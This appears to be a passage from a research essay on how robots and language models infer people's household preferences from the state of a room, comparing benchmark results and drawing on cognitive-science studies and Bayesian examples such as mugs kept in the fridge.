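TidyBot and ConSOR come closest to inferring preferences from a single state, and they did much worse than the methods with more evidence. When the furniture already held eight or more objects, the two made about the same number of errors, so a well-filled shelf seems to be about as informative as a complete earlier arrangement. But ConSOR lacks a large language model's general knowledge, so having less evidence isn't the only reason for its low score.

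The accuracy measure is strict, since an object placed even one shelf away from the correct one counts as wrong. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 people to compare predictions, and 38% to 61% of them, depending on the type of furniture, thought ContextSortLM's arrangement fitted the person's preferences perfectly. The language model was also a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably do better.

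In another respect the test was easy. The programs received the objects as a list of words, so they didn't have to recognize them. One person had also put every object in place on purpose, so none had fallen there or been left out in a hurry.

Collin and Ayub also built a harder test with whole rooms and ten organizing styles, some of them unusual. One simulated resident keeps as many objects as possible on display, and another uses only surfaces within easy reach. Residents also left some objects unplaced because those objects didn't belong in the room. ContextSortLM, now using Llama 3.3, scored 25%, compared with 38% for PEM and 39% for APOLLO. The unusual tastes don't seem to explain its low score, because it was better than PEM at deciding where things go (30% against 17%). It scored low mainly because it placed objects that it should have left alone. It handled those objects correctly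 22% of the time, compared with 56% for PEM. Another language model invented the residents, and nobody checked their preferences against real people's.

The language model may have made little use of how the room was arranged. It scored 25.1% with five objects correctly placed and 24.3% with ten, while PEM improved from 29.6% to 37.0%. Moving two of the ten objects to the wrong places lowered the language model's score by only 1.4 percentage points. Little use of the arrangement would explain this small drop, as would robustness to misplaced objects.

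Other studies also suggest that inferring a preference is harder than acting on it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 290 household preferences. When told the preference, the strongest models planned one class of tasks almost without error. They did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. Without demonstrations, accuracy fell by over a third, so general knowledge did not make up for the lack of evidence about the person.

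*Spot The Ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could locate a ball removed from sports photographs. The models were right less than 17% of the time, compared with 20–34% for people. They tended to guess near the players or the middle of the image, while people used the players' gaze and posture. These models are a year old, and newer ones may have caught up. But a robot that took the same kind of shortcut in a home would report where vases usually stand instead of what Alice did with hers.

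### The effort in a house of cards

Lindner and Shah use the house of cards to argue that general knowledge isn't needed. Most of us have never walked in on an elaborate one, and our ancestors certainly hadn't, so only the builder's obvious effort can explain why we are careful around it. Language models weaken this argument because they are trained on text about houses of cards, and would probably output advice to keep the robot away without inferring how anyone built this one.

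But that advice is about people in general. Suppose one room contains two cards leaning against each other and another contains a five-storey tower of 40 cards. If each card has a 5% chance of bringing everything down, the two cards will stand at the first attempt 90% of the time and the tower only 13% of the time, so the tower's builder would need about eight attempts on average. Somebody only passing the time would probably have given up. The robot has to know that cards fall over, which is knowledge of dynamics, to see that the tower's builder cares much more.

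A good language model has learned that too, and might estimate the effort correctly. It would then be using a model of how the state arose, even without a separate dynamics function or a step-by-step simulation of the past. General models may therefore make it unnecessary to train a backward model, but their answers still depend on whether they have learned cause and effect correctly.

People seem to make inferences from a state both with and without simulating the past. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews evidence that we reconstruct events from physical traces, but also that we store the results. Once we have worked out that a jacket on a chair means the seat is taken, we no longer need to reason about who put it there. We also tend to call somebody disorganized when we see a messy room, apparently without imagining how it got that way. Skipping that step is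 fast, but it would lead a robot to misjudge Bob, who works until midnight.

Knowledge of physics can override such associations. People normally take order as a sign that somebody was there, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that this tendency disappears, or even reverses, when gravity could have produced the order. *What happened here?* reports evidence that children also use intuitive physics to infer earlier actions from a conspicuous lack of traces, much as the robot does with Alice's unbroken vase.

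The cookie-crumb experiments give some support to the idea that people reconstruct the past rather than use shortcuts. When Lopez-Brau and colleagues asked one group to draw the path somebody had taken, the goals of those paths correlated at 0.88 with a second group's direct judgements of the goal. When people judged whether one person or two had been in the room, a statistical model based on distances and doors correlated at only 0.19 with their answers. But that model learned from just 14 other scenes at a time. A network trained on thousands of scenes might find much better shortcuts, so these results don't rule out direct prediction.

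### Common tastes, unusual tastes and accidents

For common tastes, general knowledge is often enough and sometimes works better than simulating the past. If 95% of people want their vases whole, a robot can protect Alice's vase without knowing whether she ever walked past it. This knowledge would have saved the far-away vase in the gridworld. The robot can also know that people want oxygen in the air, which no simulation of Alice's past would reveal. And it can recognize a wine stain as unwanted, while RLSP's status quo bias works against any change to the room.

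Unusual tastes are harder, because the robot has to decide when to abandon a sensible expectation. Suppose only 1% of people like to keep mugs in the fridge. Those people put a mug there 95% of the time, and everyone else does so by accident 2% of the time. After finding one mug in the fridge, the robot should be 32% sure that Alice wants it there, and after finding two, 96% sure.

That calculation assumes that Alice decided separately to put each mug in the fridge. If she absent-mindedly put in a whole tray, the second mug adds no evidence and the robot should still be only 32% sure. The photograph is the same in both cases, so the right conclusion depends on how mugs usually get into fridges. Ramachandruni and Chernova give a coffee mug in the fridge as an example of noise that ContextSortLM should learn to ignore. This is right for most people, but a method that always ignored the mug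 would never identify the people who like cold mugs.

General knowledge can also narrow down what the robot has to explain. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes people's organizing preferences with interpretable criteria, and its arrangements matched what people wanted when the weights on those criteria came from participants. A language model could suggest such criteria as features for the reward, and the robot could infer their weights from the state of Alice's room.

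Two studies combine general knowledge with planning more directly. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) infers which word a person is spelling with letter blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. Checking all of them is slow, so a simple model of letter sequences proposes likely words, and a planner tests whether the person's moves make sense for each one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots, but its hypotheses are short programs that describe what the demonstrator was trying to do.

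Both start from observed actions, but the same division of labour could work for a snapshot. Chandra and colleagues' model already matches human judgements of snapshots when it is given a short list of possible goals, and a language model could write that list. For the mugs, it might propose that Alice likes them cold, that she was distracted, or that a child was playing. The dynamics model would then only have to compare how probable the snapshot is under these three explanations. It would still need an estimate of how often distracted people put mugs in fridges.
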